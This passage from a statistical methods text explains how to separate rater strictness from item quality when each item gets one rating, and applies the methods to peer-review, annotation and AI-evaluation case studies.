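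Adding 0.61 to the score of 4 gives 4.61, which is still 0.39 below the mean. The summary is responsible for some of this remaining shortfall and the rater's inconsistency for the rest. The summary's share is σ_d²/V, so

estimated quality = μ − (σ_d²/V) × (μ − score − estimated strictness)

Single ratings determine only V, the sum of σ_d² and σ_r². The table shows three ways to split V = 1.6 between them.

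| σ_d² | σ_r² | Summary's share | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 4.66 | 3.73 to 5.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.80 | 3.54 to 6.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.125 | 4.95 | 4.13 to 5.77 |

If a team keeps only summaries with an estimated quality of at least 4.75, it would drop this summary under the first split and keep it under the other two. The bottom row has the narrowest interval even though its split attributes most of the variation to noise. With σ_d² at 0.2, the prior places nearly all summaries close to average before anyone rates them, so the narrow interval comes almost entirely from that assumption.

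The calculation also treats V and σ_s² as known. With 20 scores, the standard error of V is about 0.5. If σ_s² were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the estimated strictness would fall from 0.61 to 0.44. More ratings and more raters would reduce both uncertainties but would not help divide V into its components.

### Why the fit cannot decide

Analysts cannot use a posterior predictive check or cross-validation to choose between the rows of the table. A posterior predictive check, which analysts often use to choose between models, simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Cross-validation, another option, hides some of the ratings and measures how well the model predicts them.

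The reason is clear once we average over all the values that a summary's difficulty could take. The distribution of a single score is then

y_ir ~ N(μ − s_r, σ_d² + σ_r²)

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference of Marginalized Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (Lai, Domke and Sheldon, 2024) gives the general formula for models with normal effects and errors. It adds the variance from the effects to the variance from the errors, and when each item appears only once, the formula depends only on their sum. For this rater's next summary, all three splits predict a score with a mean of 4.39 and a variance of 1.66, of which 0.06 comes from uncertainty about strictness. The three splits therefore produce the same simulated datasets and the same predictions for hidden ratings.

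The three splits predict different data only when two raters score the same summaries. The covariance between the two raters' scores would then be 1.4, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the split.

Some checks still seem to favor one split because they measure how closely the model reproduces each score while using a summary difficulty estimated from that same score. For the summary with a 4, the fitted scores are 4.05, 4.20 and 4.34. The first split comes closest only because it attributes nearly all of the shortfall to the summary's difficulty. Setting σ_r² to zero would reproduce every score perfectly. A fair test has to predict each score without using that score to estimate the summary's difficulty.

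### What happens to the ranking

The adjustment never changes the order of summaries that the same rater scored. It adds the rater's strictness to each score and multiplies each remaining shortfall by the same positive number, so a 4 stays below a 4.5. An analyst who only wants to rank one rater's summaries can use the raw scores.

Adjustment can change the order of summaries scored by different raters. Suppose a colleague's scores average exactly 5, with the same variance as the strict rater's, and the colleague gives a summary 4.5. After adjustment, that summary is 0.5 below the mean, while the strict rater's 4 is only 0.39 below. The summary with the 4 ranks higher under all three splits, by 4.66 to 4.56 with the first, 4.80 to 4.75 with the second and 4.95 to 4.94 with the third.

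A model with extra information about the items can rank summaries differently from the rater who scored them. Suppose the summaries come from two AI systems with average qualities of 5.3 and 4.7, and half of the variance within each system reflects real differences in quality. If the strict rater gives 4.0 to a summary from the better system and 4.2 to one from the weaker system, the model estimates their qualities as 4.95 and 4.75. The order reverses because the model moves each estimate towards the average for its system.

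### Setting the origin and the priors

Single ratings show only how strict raters are relative to one another, so the analyst has to set average strictness to zero, either among the raters who took part or in the population they came from. With 15 raters and a σ_s² of 0.25, the two averages typically differ by about 0.13 points. The choice affects μ but not comparisons between raters.

The priors on the variances need more care. A common choice for each standard deviation is a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. If σ_d and a single σ_e for all raters have half-normal priors of equal width, the prior for the summary's share, σ_d²/V, is U-shaped, even though the half-normal priors look neutral. It gives a 41% probability that the share is below 0.1 or above 0.9, meaning that, once strictness is removed, the scores are almost all noise or almost all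 signal. Single ratings provide information only about V, so the posterior for the share has exactly the same U shape.

Putting one prior on the total V and a separate one on the share is clearer. The prior on V can be vague because the ratings will determine V. The prior on the share should come from outside evidence, such as measured reliabilities for similar tasks. Those figures usually count differences in strictness as error, so the share will be somewhat higher than the published reliability. A Beta(7, 13) prior, for example, has a mean of 0.35 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.16 and 0.57. For the summary rated 4, that range of shares gives estimates between 4.78 and 4.94.

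Models for categories have the same problem, and their software often comes with default priors. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe a package that fits Bayesian versions of the Dawid–Skene method. Its default prior is roughly equivalent to eight imaginary earlier ratings for each rater and each true category, with 60% accuracy. They compare it with the prior suggested in the user's guide for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, which is equivalent to six such ratings with 83% accuracy when there are two categories.

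A large dataset will usually outweigh either default if several people label each item, but with only one label per item, the choice of default may largely determine how accurate the raters appear.

### Recovering known values

Before fitting the model to the real ratings, the analyst should simulate ratings with known parameter values and check whether the model recovers them. With 15 raters, 40 summaries each and a V of 1.6, the model should recover each rater's strictness to within about 0.2 points and V to within about 0.1.

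The simulations should include several values of σ_d². With the Beta(7, 13) prior on the share, the model will estimate σ_d² at about 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.91, whatever value the analyst used to create the data. The model would therefore seem to work perfectly if the analyst chose 0.56, but if the true value were 1.4, the estimate would still be about 0.56 and the interval would exclude 1.4. Adding some second ratings to the simulated data is also an easy way to find out how many a real project would need.

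Simulation-based calibration is a more formal test of the software. The analyst draws true values from the prior, simulates ratings, fits the model and records where each true value ranks among the posterior samples. If the software is correct, every rank should be equally common over many repetitions. Modrák (2022) notes in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that earlier versions of this test could never detect a program that ignored the data and returned the prior. The test can detect such a program if the analyst also ranks a quantity that depends on the data, such as the joint likelihood.

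Even the improved test does not show whether the ratings are informative. When each item has one rating, the correct answer for the share of variance due to summaries is the prior, so a program that returns the prior will rightly pass.

### Comparing the posterior with the prior

After fitting the model to the real data, the analyst can measure how much the ratings reduced the uncertainty about each parameter. In the worked example, the variance for the rater's strictness falls from 0.25 to 0.06. This 76% reduction equals the partial-pooling weight. The ratings do not reduce the uncertainty about the summary's share of the variance.

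The same comparison can mislead for other parameters. The variance for the summary's difficulty falls by 84% with the first split, 48% with the second and 12% with the third, so the apparent amount of learning depends on the split too. A fall in variance can also mislead when σ_d² and σ_r² have separate priors. Suppose each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Once we know from the ratings that their sum is 1.6, σ_d² must be between 0 and 1.6, and the variance of its distribution falls by 90%, even though every value in that range is still equally likely.

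If each rater has their own inconsistency, the share can differ between raters, and the ceiling on σ_d² from the rater whose ratings vary least can cut off the upper end of the distribution of σ_d².

The next step is to change the prior and see which results change. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) gives a quick way to do this without refitting the model. The method raises the prior to a power above or below one, which strengthens or weakens it, and reweights the existing posterior samples to match. It then does the same to the likelihood. If a result changes with the prior but hardly at all with the likelihood, the data contain little information about it.

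For a hierarchical model, they advise changing only the top-level priors. Here those are the priors on μ, V, the share and σ_s², not the normal distributions of difficulty and strictness. The likelihood should also average over difficulty. Otherwise, strengthening the likelihood favours small values of σ_r², and the share will seem to respond to the data.

As Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge, this method cannot shift a prior's centre without changing its shape. This is a serious limitation for single ratings because the centre of the prior matters most there. Squaring the Beta(7, 13) prior makes it narrower but moves its mean only from 0.35 to 0.34, so the estimate for the summary changes by less than 0.01. The analyst therefore also has to try different centres by hand. Centring the prior on a share of 0.2 gives an estimate of 4.92, and centring it on 0.5 gives 4.80.

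Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. With one rating per item, a warning about the share is correct and should stay. A useful report would give the estimated strictness of 0.61 and the summary's estimated quality, which is between 4.80 and 4.92 for shares from 0.2 to 0.5. It would also explain where those shares came from. With no assumption about the share, the estimated quality ranges from 4.61 to 5.00.

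### Funnels

Except in very simple models, software has to explore the posterior by drawing thousands of samples. Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a ball rolling over a landscape whose low ground represents probable values. The simulation moves in small steps, and a single step size may not suit the whole landscape. The summaries' difficulties can differ by several points if σ_d is 1, but must all be within a few hundredths of zero if σ_d is 0.01. The landscape therefore narrows like a funnel as σ_d falls, and steps that work in the wide part are far too large for the narrow part.

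In their survey of these methods, *Sampling the Funnel*, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) warn that a run confined to the wide part of the funnel can look healthy on an ordinary plot of the samples, and they recommend several checks.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Divergences: steps where the simulation becomes numerically unstable | They gather at small values of σ_d or σ_s |
| E-BFMI: how freely the sampler moves between high-probability and low-probability regions | Below 0.3 |
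| R-hat: variation between independent runs compared with variation within them | 1.01 or more |

The usual remedy is to write the difficulties in non-centred form:

d_i = σ_d z_i, z_i ~ N(0, 1)

The sampler then explores the z_i, whose prior spread is always 1. In simulations with ten groups, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013) found this form most efficient when noise made the data less informative. But *Incomplete Reparameterizations and Equivalent Metrics* (2019) explains that this form creates its own funnel when the data are highly informative.

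With only one rating per item, we don't know how informative each rating is about its item. If σ_r² is close to zero, a single score almost fixes the summary's difficulty. The posterior can therefore stretch from the neck of one funnel to the neck of the other, and neither form works well throughout.

A better solution is to leave the difficulties out of the sampling. Lai and colleagues average over normal effects mathematically, sample the remaining parameters, and then draw the missing effects from their exact distribution. This helped in all their tests, which included nine models from cognitive science. The general calculation needs some algebra to run quickly, but for single ratings it is the one-line distribution given earlier. With 600 summaries, the sampler has 600 fewer unknowns to explore, so it will run more smoothly. The posterior for the share will still equal the prior.

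Optimisation, which searches for the most probable set of values, is risky. Pullin and colleagues compared it with sampling on anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients and found that it gave overconfident estimates, often closer to 0 or 1. In the basic rating model, it can fail completely. If the search includes both σ_d and the individual difficulties, the probability density rises without limit as they all approach zero, and the optimiser may return estimates that make every summary equally good.

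### Raters with very few items

Strictness also has a funnel, and the best form for it depends on how many items each rater has scored. With the values from the worked example, the partial-pooling weight is 0.24 for a rater with 2 summaries and 0.98 for a rater with 400. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida suggest starting with the non-centred form for groups with little data and considering a mixture of forms when group sizes differ greatly.

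Raters with as few as two scores should share one inconsistency value or have a tight common prior on it. If both of a rater's scores are 5, their variance is zero, and a flexible model may treat the rater as almost perfectly consistent. Because of the ceiling on σ_d², this could also lower the σ_d² estimate for the whole dataset.

With few raters, the model has little information about how much raters vary. For a panel of about five, the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* paper recommends giving each rater's parameters independent priors instead of estimating a population distribution for raters.

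### Solutions with the labels reversed

Models for yes-or-no labels can have two solutions that fit equally well. Suppose 30% of items are truly yes, and a rater says yes to 80% of the true yeses and 10% of the true noes. The rater will say yes 31% of the time. If we swap the meanings of the two categories, 70% of items are truly yes and the rater says yes to 10% of those and 80% of the rest, which also gives 31%. If some runs of the sampler converge to one solution and some to the other, R-hat will be well above 1.01. If all the runs converge to the reversed solution, R-hat may not show a problem.

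Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, rule out the reversed solution by requiring every rater to say yes more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no. They caution against this constraint when the data include both cooperative and adversarial raters. They also use weak priors to keep the parameters within a reasonable range, and average over the unknown true categories so that the sampler handles only continuous quantities. R-hat was below 1.01 for every parameter in all 18 models they fitted.

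When each item has one label, the constraint rules out the mirror-image solution, but raters could still be anywhere from barely better than guessing to perfect.

Score models with a multiplier a_r have a similar problem. Reversing the signs of a rater's multiplier and of the difficulties of that rater's items does not change the predictions. When raters share items, the signs for all raters have to be reversed together, so there are two solutions. When each item has one rating, the signs can be reversed separately for each rater, so 15 raters give 2^15 = 32,768 equally good solutions. Requiring every multiplier to be positive leaves only one of these, but does not determine the multipliers' sizes.

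### What the dentists' shared X-rays provide

Han and colleagues could test their models because their items had several ratings. In one dataset, the same five dentists judged whether each of roughly 4,000 dental X-rays showed early decay. Pullin and colleagues use the same data and list how often each combination of answers occurred. All five dentists judged the tooth healthy in 1,880 cases, and only the fifth dentist saw decay in another 789.

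If each X-ray had gone to only one dentist, the data would have shown only that the fifth dentist gave positive answers more often. That could mean spotting decay the others missed or raising false alarms. Because the dentists rated the same X-rays, the model can be used to estimate how well each one recognises decay and how well each recognises healthy teeth. The estimates suggest that the fifth dentist was much better at recognising decay. They depend on the model's assumptions, including that dentists' errors are independent once the true condition is known.

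The overlap also reveals when a model is wrong. Han and colleagues checked whether simulated data matched the real numbers of positive votes for each dentist and each X-ray. They report a probability for each comparison, and values near zero indicate a poor match.

| Model | Votes per dentist | Votes per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 0.462 | Below 0.001 |
| Dawid–Skene with items that differ in how hard they are to judge | 0.468 | 0.218 |

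Both models reproduce the dentists' totals, but the votes per X-ray show that the Dawid–Skene model leaves out something important. Cross-validation also favours the model with item difficulty. With one rating per X-ray, each X-ray would have zero or one positive vote, and the number with one would equal the dentists' combined total. The analyst could then check the models only against the totals, which both reproduce.

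The models did worse on a second dataset, in which nearly 200 online workers labelled pairs of sentences. None of the 18 reproduced its votes per item well. Han and colleagues point out that these workers each gave far fewer ratings than the dentists and that more of them answered without regard to the item.

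## How large rater effects are in real data

Analysts who need a prior for the items' share of the variance usually take it from an earlier study, but published estimates of rater effects vary greatly.

### The H1 Connect study

The largest recent estimates come from H1 Connect, a website where invited specialists recommend published biomedical papers. Each specialist rates a paper as Good, Very Good or Exceptional and can add tags such as "New Finding" or "Good for Teaching". Ward and colleagues analysed 239,521 ratings from 12,649 specialists, an average of about 19 per specialist and 1.24 per paper.

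The first model has one term for each paper and one for each judge, like the basic rater model. The second adds a term for each of 5,038 journals. The third uses six factors condensed from the tags and gives every judge a separate slope for each factor, so one judge can reward novelty more than another does.

| Model | Judges' average strictness | Judges' slopes | Papers and journals | Left over |
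|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and judges | 26% | – | 18% | 56% |
| With journals | 25% | – | 15% | 60% |
| With tags and slopes | 11.5% | 49.5% | 7% | 32% |

In the third model, judges account for 61% of the variance, while papers and journals account for 7%. Ward and colleagues conclude that ratings depend more on the judge than on the paper.

Accounting for journals lowered the share of variance due to papers alone from 18% to 10% but barely changed the share due to judges. If some judges had looked generous only because they favoured famous journals, the judges' share should have fallen too. The gender and location of judges and authors explained less than 1% of the variance.

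Ward and colleagues also repeated the third model on about 76,500 ratings, keeping only papers with at least two judges who had each rated at least two papers. The results were similar, except that average strictness accounted for less. They then shuffled the factor scores, so that a judge's rating of one paper appeared beside the tags of another. The share for slopes fell from 49% to 0.6%, which rules out the model being flexible enough to find slopes in any data.

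### Do personal weightings explain half the variance?

The 49.5% is probably far too high. Ward and colleagues report a conditional R² of .42 for the third model, so the whole model explains 42% of the variance, but the shares for judges, papers and journals add up to 68%.

The likely reason is the way they added up the slopes. They took the variance components from the fitted model and expressed each as a percentage of the total. This works for the judges' average strictness, which is in rating points. A slope is in rating points per unit of the tag factor, so its variance depends on the factor's units. If we measured people's height in metres instead of centimetres, the variance of a slope for height would be 10,000 times larger, although the predictions would be the same. Johnson (2014), in *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models*, explains that the variance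 a slope contributes depends on the values of the predictor. With one uncorrelated slope, the contribution is

variance from the slope = variance of the slope × average squared value of the predictor

We can estimate the slopes' true contribution from the R². If the model explains 42% of the variance, the leftover term is the other 58%. That term is 32 units out of 100 in the published shares, so the true total is 32/0.58, or about 55 units. The leftover term, the judges' average strictness, and the papers and journals account for 50.5 of these. The average effect of the tags, which explains 1.8% of the variance, accounts for about one more. That leaves about 3.7 units for the slopes.

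| Source | Published share | Share implied by the R² |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' average strictness | 11.5% | 21% |
| Judges' slopes | 49.5% | 7% |
| Papers and journals | 7% | 13% |
| Average effect of tags | Not included | 2% |
| Left over | 32% | 58% |

On this calculation, judges account for about 28% of the variance, roughly twice as much as papers and journals. That is close to the result from the second model, which had no slopes. The calculation assumes that the R² accounts for the factor's units, as it does in Johnson's method. If the R² had been calculated without the slopes, it would have been about .38.

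The improvement in fit also suggests that the slopes are small. Adding journals improved the likelihood-ratio statistic, a standard measure of fit, by 25,803, while adding the tags and slopes improved it by only 6,589. With 19 ratings per judge, slopes that explained half the variance should have improved it by tens of thousands. The permutation test cannot show whether the slopes explained 7% or 49.5% of the variance, because shuffling would reduce the slopes to almost nothing in either case.

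### Judges who choose their papers and tags

Even the smaller figures depend on which papers each judge chose to review. When the website was called F1000Prime, judges could review any paper that interested them (Bornmann, 2014, *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*). Suppose one judge writes only about landmark discoveries and another recommends a solid paper every month. The first will give more Exceptional ratings even if both have the same standards, and the model may count some of that difference as leniency. The result stayed stable when journals were added to the model, so it is less likely to come from judges choosing papers from different journals, but papers in the same journal can still differ greatly.

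Choosing papers also narrows their range of quality. All three ratings are positive, and *The five deadly sins of science publishing* puts the recommended papers at 1–2% of the biomedical literature. A narrower range increases the judges' share of the variance. If the standard deviation of the papers' quality were twice as large, the variance would be four times as large. With the same judges, the papers' share in the first model would rise from 18% to 47% and the judges' share would fall from 26% to 17%.

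The judge who rates a paper also chooses its tags, which causes a different problem. Suppose Ana adds "New Finding" only to papers that excite her, while Ben adds it to anything with original data. The tag will predict high ratings from Ana but not from Ben, so Ana will seem to value novelty more. They may value it equally and just use the tag differently. Shuffling the tags removes the pattern in either case, so the permutation test cannot distinguish a difference in values from a difference in tagging. Distinguishing them would require tags from someone other than the judge.

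Most papers have only one rating. *F1000 recommendations as a new data source for research evaluation* (2013) counted 102,360 recommended papers, of which 81.1% had a single recommendation. In the newer data the figure must be at least 76%. Only papers with more than one rating help separate the papers' share from the leftover term, so the analysis without single-rated papers is a weak check on that share.

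A paper that attracts two raters may also be unusual, and the second rater can see the first one's score. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013), in *The Assessment of Science*, found a correlation of 0.26 between two scores for 1,328 papers from the same website that had at least two ratings. In a separate set of 716 papers, two raters scored each paper independently and in confidence, and their scores correlated at 0.36. The website's correlation may be lower because its papers had a narrower range, although seeing the first score would tend to raise it.

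Some of this agreement may also come from the journal's reputation. When Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki controlled for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.15. Better journals may publish better papers, so this adjustment probably also removes some agreement about real quality. But if both assessors gave extra credit to a famous journal, a rater model would count that shared error as a difference between papers.

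### Four raters for every proposal

*Too Late to Prune*, an experiment on teams using generative AI, shows strictness more clearly because the raters did not choose what to score. Four people rated nearly 400 product proposals from 148 teams, without knowing which team wrote each proposal or what access to AI that team had. They scored originality, appropriateness and elaboration, mainly on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined these scores into one creativity score.

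The four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Two raters were stricter than average, by 1.37 and 0.24 points, and two were more lenient, by 0.67 and 0.94 points. The strictest and most lenient were both industry experts, so similar backgrounds did not produce similar standards. The 2.31-point gap between them was almost five times the 0.49-point benefit of having AI during the team's search for ideas.

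A model with separate terms for teams, proposals and raters divides the variance as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Teams and proposals | 0.292 | 15% |
| Raters' strictness | 1.089 | 54% |
| Left over | 0.629 | 31% |

A single rating had a reliability of 0.17, and the average of all four ratings had a reliability of 0.44. The table's figure for one rating is slightly lower because the model first removes average differences between tasks and experimental conditions, some of which are real differences in quality.

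If each proposal had gone to one of these raters at random, strictness would have been the easiest part to correct, because each rater would have scored about 98 proposals, enough to estimate their average score to within about 0.1 points. Once strictness is removed, differences between proposals account for 0.292/(0.292 + 0.629), or 0.32, of the remaining variance.

The single ratings would have shown only that the share was not very high. The rater with the narrowest spread had a standard deviation of 0.74, or a variance of 0.55. If all four raters stretched the scale equally, the variance between items could be at most 0.55. The repeated ratings gave an estimate of about half that.

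The strictness estimate comes from only four raters, so it would be a poor guide to other groups. If strictness is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its variance runs from about 0.35 to 15. Strictness made up about 11% of the variance in the biology students' peer grades and 26% in the simplest H1 Connect model, so there is no typical figure to use. Random assignment usually makes such a figure unnecessary.

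### When people rate the same thing again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable ratings in two datasets of the kind that developers use to train AI models on human feedback. In PRISM, people score AI responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of similar prompts and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

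| Dataset | Pairs | At least 15 points apart | Average difference | Median person's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 23.7 points | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 16.3 points | 36.7% |

These percentages don't measure how often people change their minds. For PRISM, a robustness check with the same similarity threshold uses 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the inconsistent share rises from 20% to 55%. More importantly, similar prompts can have different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had the same response, and only 44 also came from the same AI model. In the 71 pairs with different responses, the person may have liked one response more.

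In the 44 exact repeats, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

PluriHarms provides a better estimate of how often repeat ratings differ, although its repeats are reworded prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, and people gave these prompts 281 pairs of ratings. The two ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Large differences were much more common for some requests than for others.

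| Request | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5.0% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |

The reactor's average harm rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. Random changes of mind would mostly cancel out over 91 people, so the wording must have mattered. An analyst who used these differences to estimate day-to-day noise would overestimate it.

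Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. However, their measure of inconsistency starts from how much an annotator's ratings vary between prompts on the same theme. The ratings of an annotator who separates mild requests from serious ones will vary more than those of one who rates them all near 100, so some of the annotators removed may have been more discerning.

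The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated the items exactly. People chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases when they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 when they had called it slightly better. They may not notice such changes. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators did not detect that their preferences had been swapped.

Stable raters can still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, repeated scores barely changed, but Krippendorff's alpha between people was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For ratings like these, lasting differences in interpretation probably matter more than variation from one occasion to the next.

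### Borrowing an earlier estimate

A prior for the items' share should come from data with similar raters, items and rating scale, because published results as a whole could support almost any value. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated AI responses. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.61 for the seven text-labelling tasks where people agreed more and 0.28 for the other seven.

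The type of coefficient also matters, because different coefficients can give different values for the same scores. For the creativity scores in *Too Late to Prune*, alpha is 0.03, the reliability of a single rating is 0.17, the reliability of four raters' average is 0.44, and the items' share of the variance after correcting for strictness is 0.32. Only the last is suitable for setting a prior on that share. Raw agreement is even less useful. In Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's independent ratings, assessors gave the same score 47% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 40%.

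| Earlier estimate | Possible use as a prior |
|---|---|
| 0.32 from the product proposals | Items' share, for similar experts scoring a similar range of proposals |
| 0.24 from the first H1 Connect model, 18/(18 + 56) | Items' share, for brief recommendations of papers that judges choose |
| 0.36 from the independently rated papers | A rough lower guide to the items' share, because strictness counts as error |
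| 49.5% for H1 Connect judges' slopes | None |
| 20% or 55% inconsistent pairs in PRISM | None, because many pairs contain different responses |
| 68% repeated choices after three days | Stability of pairwise choices, but not the variance of scores |

When the raters and the scale are the same but the items differ, borrowing the error variance is better than borrowing the share of variance that lies between items. Suppose the product raters score a new set of shortlisted proposals, with one rating per proposal, and the scores have a variance of 0.70 after correcting for strictness. Borrowing the earlier share of 0.32 would give a between-item variance of 0.22. Borrowing the error variance of 0.63 would give 0.07, a share of only 0.10. The second estimate is more plausible because shortlisting makes the proposals more alike, but the raters have no reason to become more careful.

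Small errors in the borrowed error variance can change the result of this subtraction a lot. If the raters' error variance had fallen to 0.55, the variance between items would be 0.15, twice the original estimate. If the new scores had a total variance of only 0.60, the borrowed error variance would be larger than the total, which is impossible. The analyst would then know that the raters had become more consistent or had started using less of the scale.

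Variances don't transfer between rating scales of different lengths, such as 7 points and 100, because their units differ. Only the share of variance could carry over, and even that is doubtful if the old scale had three levels, because rounding hides small differences between items. Neither figure can be safely reused for different raters. Trained experts and temporary online workers may differ in error variance even if they use the same form to score the same items.

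The prior also needs to be wider than the earlier study's margin of error, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the new project is similar enough to that study. With nearly 400 proposals and four raters, the 0.32 estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, or slightly more because proposals from the same team are alike. The Beta(7, 13) prior used earlier has a range of 0.16 to 0.57, which is wide enough to include 0.24, 0.32 and the average reliability of 0.34 that Bornmann cites from 48 studies of journal peer review. It would be badly wrong for a task like the one with the 0.967 correlation.

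A team can also replace much of this guesswork with new ratings from its own raters, using its own scale and items. In the running example, collecting a second independent rating for about 70 randomly chosen items would give an estimate of the items' share with a standard error of 0.10, the same as the standard deviation of the Beta(7, 13) prior.

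## Comparing AI systems with one rating per output

A team choosing between two AI systems mostly needs each system's average score, and can work out the uncertainty of that average without knowing how much of the variance comes from the items. An analyst does need to know that share to judge a single summary.

### More outputs or more ratings

As in the hierarchical rater model, and leaving strictness aside for now, n outputs with K ratings each give

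variance of the system's mean = σ_d²/n + σ_e²/(nK)

If the budget covers B ratings in total, then n = B/K and

variance of the system's mean = (Kσ_d² + σ_e²)/B

Raising K increases the σ_d² term and leaves the σ_e² term unchanged, so K = 1 is best however noisy the raters are. An extra rating helps average out the raters' errors whether it goes to a new output or one already rated, but only a new output also helps average out the chance variation in which outputs the team tested.

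This section uses rounder invented values, σ_d² = σ_e² = 1. With 400 ratings, the standard errors are as follows.

| Ratings per output | Outputs | Standard error of the system's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.112 |

A team that rates everything twice would need 600 ratings to match the precision of 400 single ones.

Single ratings are also enough to estimate the standard error of the mean. Their variance is σ_d² + σ_e², so dividing the observed variance of the scores by n gives the variance of the mean without estimating the two components separately.

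The argument applies when a new output costs no more than a second rating of an old one. AI systems can produce thousands of outputs cheaply, but a specialist may need an hour to write a good test question. If preparing a new item costs c times as much as one rating, the best K is about √(cσ_e²/σ_d²). With equal variances, a second rating is worthwhile only when a new item costs more than twice as much as a rating.

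Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for yes-or-no labels. To find the better of two classifiers with a fixed number of noisy labels, it is best to label as many items as possible, once each. Suppose two classifiers give different answers on some items, the better one is right on 60% of those, and each human label is right 70% of the time. With single labels on 300 such items, 54% of labels should favour the better classifier, and the team would pick it about 92% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises label accuracy to 78%, but 300 labels then cover only 100 items, and the chance of picking the better classifier falls to about 87%.

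### Cancelling strictness

Suppose five raters score one system, five others score another, and the variance of rater strictness, σ_s², is 0.25. Strictness then adds a variance of 0.25/5 to each system's mean, which is a standard error of 0.22. For the difference between the means, the standard error from strictness is 0.32. With 400 single ratings per system, the outputs and the raters' errors contribute only 0.10. Testing more outputs would not reduce the error from strictness, because the same raters would score them.

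As in the experiment with product proposals, strictness cancels if the same raters score both systems in equal shares, and nobody has to estimate it. Unequal shares leave some of it behind. If a_r is the share of system A's outputs that rater r scores and b_r the share of B's, strictness lowers A's mean relative to B's by

Σ (a_r − b_r) s_r

If Ana is one point stricter than average and scores 40% of A's outputs but 20% of B's, her strictness lowers A's average rating by 0.2 points relative to B's. Assigning each output at random to one of the five raters leaves a standard error of only about 0.03 points from uneven shares. Having each rater score the same share of A's outputs as of B's removes that error.

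A rater's taste for one system does not cancel when the systems are compared. If one system writes long, chatty answers, raters who like them will favour it on every prompt. Suppose these tastes have a variance of 0.05 for each system. With five raters, they contribute √(2 × 0.05/5), or 0.14, to the standard error of the difference, which is more than the outputs and errors contribute. Using more raters reduces this contribution without requiring more ratings per output. With twenty raters who each score 20 outputs from each system, it falls to 0.07 for the same total number of ratings.

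The standard error should allow for these tastes too. A simple way is to calculate the gap between the systems separately for each rater, then base the standard error on the spread of those gaps. Suppose five raters put system A ahead by 0.50, 0.05, 0.35, −0.10 and 0.20 points. The average gap is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.11. With only five raters, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.09 to 0.49. Treating all 800 scores as independent would give an interval of about 0.00 to 0.40 in this example, which would be far too narrow if tastes were strong.

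Using the same prompts for both systems removes another source of noise, since some prompts are hard for any system. If half of σ_d² comes from the prompt, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.100 to 0.087. If one person also scores both answers to a prompt, which still leaves one rating per output, that person's reaction to the prompt cancels out of the difference too. For instance, a rater who dislikes medical questions will mark both answers down.

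### The translation study

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested these choices on machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation as major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into a score. The data cover 181 documents, with 15 systems translating from English into German and 13 into Chinese. For each document, the same three raters, from a pool of seven for German or six for Chinese, scored every system's translation. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, usually single sentences.

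With three ratings for everything, Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by keeping only some of the ratings. They then asked how often a repeat of a study would support its conclusions:

stable ranking probability = share of ordered pairs of studies in which every significant difference in one study has the same direction in the other

If a study finds system A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the repeat must put both pairs in the same order, though its differences need not be significant. A weakness of this measure is that a study too small to find any significant difference counts as perfectly stable. But many of these systems were so far apart that almost every simulated study distinguished them, and about a dozen other measures led to the same conclusions on the main questions.

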